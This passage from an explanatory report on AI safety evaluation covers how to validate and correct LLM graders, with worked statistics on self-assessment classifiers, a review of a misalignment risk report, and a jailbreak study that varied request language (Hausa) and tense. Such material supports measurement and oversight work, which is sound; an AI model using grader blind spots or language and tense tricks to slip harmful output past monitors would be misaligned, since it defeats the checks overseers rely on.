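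The same reasoning applies to whole safety assessments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for the evaluation organisation METR whether Anthropic had good grounds to call the risk from misaligned models low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light, was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and had a much wider subject than graders.

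The doubt matters because a reassuring result is evidence only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose an assessment gives a "low risk" result for 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. Someone who initially thought a model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous should be only 54% confident that it is safe after seeing a "low risk" result. To address such a doubt, a developer could run the assessment on models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, which is a larger-scale version of planting cases.

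### Reference labels made by another model

Human labels are expensive, so developers sometimes check a grader against a stronger one. Anthropic's self-assessment method, in which Claude rates the safety of its own conversations, flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

The share of misuse that self-assessment catches cannot be calculated from these figures alone. If the classifier finds 80% of all misuse and never raises a false alarm, self-assessment finds 78% of that 80%, or 62% of all misuse, plus an unknown share of the misuse the classifier missed. Its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

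The false-positive rate is ambiguous too. Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. That is probably better evidence of its value than the 78%, but any of this misuse that the classifier missed would count as a false positive when the two are compared. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, if the classifier flags one conversation in 200, only about 28% of self-assessment's flags will match the classifier's.

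The comparison also can't reveal harmful conversations that both models mark as harmless, and there may be many of these if the classifier runs on a related model. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that Anthropic's models in particular give very similar judgments. It also found that averaging scores from several providers' models consistently beat running one model several times. But its reference labels came from a review by several models, which may have favoured methods that combine models.

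Model-made labels are still useful for choosing which conversations people should label. When two models each pass or flag every conversation, a team can have people label a sample from each of the four combinations of verdicts and scale up the results. The human labels on conversations where the models disagree show which model is right more often, and those on conversations both models passed give at least a rough idea of what both miss.

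### What the guidance asks for and what it costs

Under Anthropic's wellbeing guidance, evaluators should calibrate graders against expert labels, publish the level of agreement and read a sample of transcripts by hand. Google's October 2026 guidance, described by Lagonsin (2026) in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, also calls for comparison with experts and recommends agreement measures that correct for chance, such as kappa.

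Anthropic advises averaging repeated runs to reduce variation. Google wants evaluators to measure the variation, and treats large swings as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that LLM judges contradict themselves between runs. An evaluator can follow both companies' advice by recording the variation before averaging. The average alone would hide an ambiguous rubric.

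Google suggests that consensus between at least two judge models can help teams notice deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. This works if only one judge changes, but if both make the same mistake, their agreement will only make the team more confident in it. Anthropic lists a model grading itself or a related model as a common flaw in evaluations. Self-assessment is meant to find conversations worth reviewing, which a team can check by other means, whereas a published safety score usually gets no such check.

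Both companies recommend splitting a broad judgement into separate criteria, but MagicSchool reduced false alarms partly by telling judges to assess the response as a whole instead of going through a checklist. The two approaches differ mostly in how they combine the results. If a response fails whenever it breaks any one criterion, false alarms accumulate, as they do when a judge checks rules one at a time. Reporting a separate result for each criterion avoids this and shows where the judge is weak.

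Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 items for simple evaluations and 100 for long conversations. These minimums are for the evaluation itself and may be too small for validating its grader. If 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful and the grader catches 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 56% to 94%.

Validating a grader mainly takes people's time. Five labels on each of 500 outputs, at two minutes per label, take about 83 hours, and expert labels or separate results for several languages can multiply that. When the grader changes, the team can run the new version on the stored outputs and compare its grades with the old labels, which needs only computation. When the tested model changes, people have to label its new outputs, so a developer who releases a new model every few months has to repeat the labeling each time.

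## How can known grader error be corrected in the reported score?

Once a validation has measured how often a grader is wrong, an evaluator can correct the reported score for those errors. Epidemiologists have long done this with screening tests, which also miss some cases and flag some healthy people. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and they set out the correction.

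### From the observed rate to the true rate

Let t be the true share of harmful outputs and p the share that the grader flags. Some flags are on harmful outputs and the rest are false alarms, so

p = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms in t gives p = t × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity), and therefore

t = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

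The Rogan-Gladen estimator subtracts the grader's false positive rate (1 minus specificity) from the share of outputs it flagged, then divides the result by sensitivity minus the false positive rate. In the earlier example, a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flagged 12.5% of one model's outputs and 5.75% of a safer model's. The estimator gives 0.075/0.75, or 10%, for the first model and 0.0075/0.75, or 1%, for the second, which are the true rates.

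*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied attack success rates by the judge's precision, which is half of this correction. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful outputs the judge missed. The full correction also divides by sensitivity. For the first model, precision is 64%, so the corrected rate is again 10% (12.5% × 0.64 / 0.80).

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate. At 0 the formula fails, because the flags contain no information about t. Near 0 the formula is almost useless, because it multiplies any error in p by 1/J. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the average accuracy of 53% to 57% in *A Coin Flip for Safety* corresponds to a J of 0.06 to 0.14. At those values, an error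 of one percentage point in p becomes an error of 7 to 17 points in t.

The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a corrected rate below zero when specificity is 95% and the grader flags only 3% of outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on a model's judgements of whether pairs of items from peer reviews were similar, and replaced negative results with zero. That is reasonable if the cause is chance, but Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that a negative result may also mean the error rates come from material unlike the material being scored.

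Edwards and colleagues also show how uncertain a corrected rate can be. Of 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test in East Africa, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from 0 to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance arises because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV. When harm is rare, an evaluator likewise needs many harmless outputs in the validation set, because a small error in specificity can be as large as the harm rate.

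### When the same correction serves two models

Graders often detect one model's harmful outputs more reliably than another's. In this example, model B is more harmful than model A, but the grader misses more of its harmful outputs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10% | 12% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Observed rate | 13.5% | 12.8% |
| Corrected with the model's own error rates | 10% | 12% |
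| Corrected with model A's error rates | 10% | 9.2% |

The raw scores make the worse model look safer. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates restores the right order, but using model A's rates for both does not. A shared correction can't change the order, because it subtracts the same amount from both scores and divides them by the same positive number. Since that number is less than 1, the division also widens the gap, here from 0.7 to 0.8 points in the worse model's favor.

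Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal in real data. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a shared correction put it 33 points behind. The 95% confidence interval for the shared correction ran from −49 to −19 points, so a reader could not have told that the sign was wrong. Separate corrections gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from −64 to +53 points because J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers.

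Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them, and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. A clear difference is a good reason not to share the correction, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind even though the two models were almost exactly level.

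A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank two models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with an agreement rate of r can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. With 95% agreement, it could overstate one model's score by 5 points and understate another's by 5, so the order is guaranteed to be correct only if the true gap is more than 10 points.

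### Reading a published validation table

An evaluator who takes error rates from a paper has to check their denominators. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) sent three leading models harmful requests in English and Hausa, a West African language, and varied the tense. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the judge, labelled 933 of the 1,440 replies unsafe, an attack success rate of 64.8%. Experts labelled a random sample of 270 replies, and its labels matched theirs on 234.

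The paper gives the judge a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%. Both figures appear to be shares of all 270 replies, since the paper counts 26 missed violations, which is 9.6% of 270, and the other 10 mismatches are 3.7%. The Rogan-Gladen formula instead requires the rates as normally defined, with false positives as a share of the safe replies and false negatives as a share of the unsafe ones. The reported precision of 94.4% makes it possible to reconstruct the confusion table to within a couple of replies.

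| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 169 | 10 | 179 |
| Judge: safe | 26 | 65 | 91 |
| Total | 195 | 75 | 270 |

The judge's sensitivity is 169/195 and its specificity is 65/75, both about 87%. It therefore missed about 13% of the unsafe replies, not 1 in 10 as the paper states, and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. Said and Sani report a kappa of 0.692 for agreement between their two experts, but this figure may instead describe agreement between the judge and the experts' labels, since kappa for that comparison, calculated from the reconstructed table, is 0.69.

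Correcting with the reconstructed error rates raises the attack success rate from 64.8% to 70.2%. The misread rates would give 70.5%, so the mistake hardly matters here. It would matter a lot for a safer model. If the judge flagged 15% of replies, the corrected rate would be 2.3% with the reconstructed error rates and 13% with the misread ones.

Said and Sani describe their attack success rates as conservative lower bounds because the judge made more false negatives than false positives. This is true of the overall rate but not of every part of the study. A judge that mislabels 13% of harmful replies and 13% of harmless ones understates harm only when more than half the replies are harmful. For requests in the future tense, the reported rate was 42.8%, and correcting for these errors lowers it to about 40%.

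For Gemini 3 Pro's replies to English requests in the past tense, the reported rate was 91.7% and the corrected rate is 107%. A judge that catches 87% of unsafe replies should flag at most about 87% of a set of replies, even if all of them are unsafe. This set had only 60 replies, so the excess could be due to chance, but the judge may also have been more sensitive to these replies than to the rest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that allows the judge's error rates to vary between kinds of output.

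### Prediction-powered inference

A second way to correct a score doesn't require sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the grader's average over a large set of outputs, then use a smaller labelled sample to estimate how far that average is from the human one:

corrected rate = grader's mean on all outputs + mean of (human label − grader's verdict) on the labelled sample.

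A harmful output counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, so each miss adds 1 to the sum of differences and each false alarm subtracts 1. Said and Sani's sample of 270 has 26 misses and 10 false alarms, so the mean difference is (26 − 10)/270, or 5.9 percentage points. Adding this to the reported rate of 64.8% gives a corrected rate of 70.7%.

The 95% confidence interval is the corrected rate plus or minus

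1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the verdicts / N),

where n is the number of labelled outputs and N the number that only the grader scored. Using all 1,440 replies for N as an approximation, the two terms are 0.130/270 and 0.228/1,440. The margin is about 5 points, so the interval runs from roughly 66% to 76%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 270 labels, and having the judge score more replies would barely reduce it.

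This method requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the kind of output being scored. If they are, a bad grader widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns against using the same data to train the predictor and to correct it, because the errors then look too small. A developer who revised a judge's prompt until the judge matched a set of labels therefore needs new labels for the correction.

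If the grader is poor enough, adding its verdicts makes the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, λ:

corrected rate = human mean on the sample + λ × (grader's mean on the other outputs − grader's mean on the sample).

With λ at 0, this is the human average alone, and with λ at 1 it is the original method. The best value depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels, and is about 0.53 for Said and Sani's judge. The reconstructed table gives these results:

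| Method | Estimated share of unsafe replies | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 64.8% | ±2.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 72.2% | ±5.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 70.2% | ±6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70.7% | ±5.0 points |
| The same with λ at 0.53 | 71.2% | ±4.2 points |

The judge alone gives the worst estimate, and its margin of error is the smallest only because it leaves out the judge's mistakes. All the margins are somewhat too small, since the study reused the same 60 requests across languages, tenses and models, and replies to the same request are probably alike.

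### Choosing and reporting a correction

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than the human labels alone because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors and leaves out the direct evidence that 72.2% of a random sample was unsafe. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the labelled outputs are a random sample.

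Rogan-Gladen intervals can be much wider than weighted prediction-powered intervals. Chen, Lu and colleagues used two LLM judges to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, with human labels for about 40 to 50 comparisons in each test. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were on average 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to be of much use for a share that must lie between 0 and 100%. The weighted prediction-powered intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should.

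Weighting doesn't make every comparison accurate. In Fiedler's biology test, the weighted estimate correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points when the true gap was 4.8, just below the interval of 5.9 to 23.7.

Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the labels come from a set with a different base rate. Suppose a developer labels outputs from a model with a 10% harm rate, using the grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The mean human-minus-grader difference is −2.5 points. A later model has a harm rate of 1%, and the grader flags 5.75% of its outputs. Reusing the old difference gives 3.25%, more than three times the true rate, while Rogan-Gladen gives 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. But it works only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, an assumption that failed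 in Fiedler's test. Labeling new outputs from each model avoids this problem, so it is the better choice for a published comparison.

Lee and colleagues recommend publishing the corrected score with a confidence interval that covers uncertainty from both the test outputs and the labels. They also show how to divide a labelling budget. For a fairly accurate grader, the interval is shortest when

harmless outputs / harmful outputs = (1/p − 1) × √(false-positive rate / miss rate).

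If p is 12.5%, the false-positive rate is 5% and the miss rate is 20%, the ratio is 7 × 0.5, or 3.5 harmless outputs for every harmful one. An evaluator can estimate the two error rates from a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind, but the ratio will be rough with so few labels.

Using human labels alone sometimes gives a better estimate than using them to correct a judge's scores. Lee and colleagues compare the Rogan-Gladen estimate with a plain human count that uses the same number of labels. Even with unlimited judged outputs, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be about 85% to beat the human count when half the outputs are harmful. The requirement rises to 93% when 10% are harmful and to 99% when 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

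Fiedler's reporting checklist lists the details a reader needs to check a correction. A report should name the correction method, give the number of labels, and state whether each model had its own set. It should also give the grader's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and say which sources of random error the score's interval includes. If J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favourable result.

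### Why a grader saves few labels

If every new model needs its own labels, a developer will want to know how few are enough. Dorner and colleagues prove that the weighted form of prediction-powered inference is the best possible unbiased method in a common setting, and that even with unlimited grader verdicts it makes n labels worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the grader's verdicts. In Said and Sani's sample ρ² is about 0.48, so the 270 labels could be worth at most about 520.

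They then show that a judge no more accurate than the tested model has a ρ² of at most 0.5, so it can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The proof assumes that labels and verdicts are both yes-or-no, that the evaluator samples outputs at random, and that the method is unbiased and doesn't use information about which prompts are harder to judge. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model gets its task right.

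On a safety test, a correct output is a safe one. A grader that passed every output would agree with people only on the safe ones. The last assumption therefore holds for any grader that agrees with people no more often than this useless one. When harm is rare, that includes graders that seem very good.

The grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity is an example. If 1% of outputs are harmful, it agrees with people about 95% of the time, below the 99% that passing everything would achieve. The correlation follows from

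ρ² = J² × t(1 − t) / [p(1 − p)],

which gives 0.10. At best, 500 labels are then worth about 560. If 10% of outputs are harmful, ρ² is 0.46 and the same 500 labels are worth up to about 930. As a model becomes safer, the grader saves fewer labels, even if its error rates don't change.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on question answering and chatbot comparisons, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used. A better judge raises the limit if it makes fewer mistakes than the tested model, and one that makes half as many raises it from two to four. To reach four on a safety test where 2% of outputs are harmful, the judge would have to be wrong on no more than 1% of outputs.

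The other ways around the limit are to sample more cleverly and to choose tasks that are much easier to judge than to do. Dorner and colleagues found that dividing the test into groups of similar items and correcting each group separately rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than a factor of two compared with ordinary grouped sampling. Developers can at least plan how many labels they need, using the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). The paper warns that treating a model's predictions as true labels overstates a study's statistical power.

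### Two groups of annotators, two corrected rates

These corrections fix the average score but not individual verdicts, so the evaluator still doesn't know which flagged outputs are harmless. The corrections also don't help if the rubric defines the wrong harm, because they only move the score closer to the one people would have given using that rubric.

The correction also doesn't specify whose labels to use. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or have already resolved their differences by a fixed procedure. With contested labels, t is the share of outputs that a particular group of people calls harmful, so t can differ between groups for the same outputs.

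Suppose a grader flags 12% of a model's 10,000 outputs. Two groups of careful annotators then label the same random sample of 1,000, in which the grader flagged 120.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the group calls harmful | 80 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged by the grader | 64 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 93.9% | 97.5% |
| Corrected harm rate | 8% | 20% |

The raw score of 12% is too high by group 1's standard and too low by group 2's. Each correction is right by its own group's standard, and for this random sample Rogan-Gladen and prediction-powered inference give the same answers. The 95% margins are about 2 points, and more labels would shrink them but would not close the 12-point gap between the groups. Real gaps can be larger. In the DICES conversations, replacing the crowd's majority labels with those of Google's safety experts would raise the harm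 rate by 26 points.

Pooling the groups' labels gives a single corrected rate, but that rate depends on each group's share of the labels. If each output gets one label and half the labels come from each group, the rate is 14%. If four fifths come from group 1, it is 10.4%, even though the model and the grader are the same.
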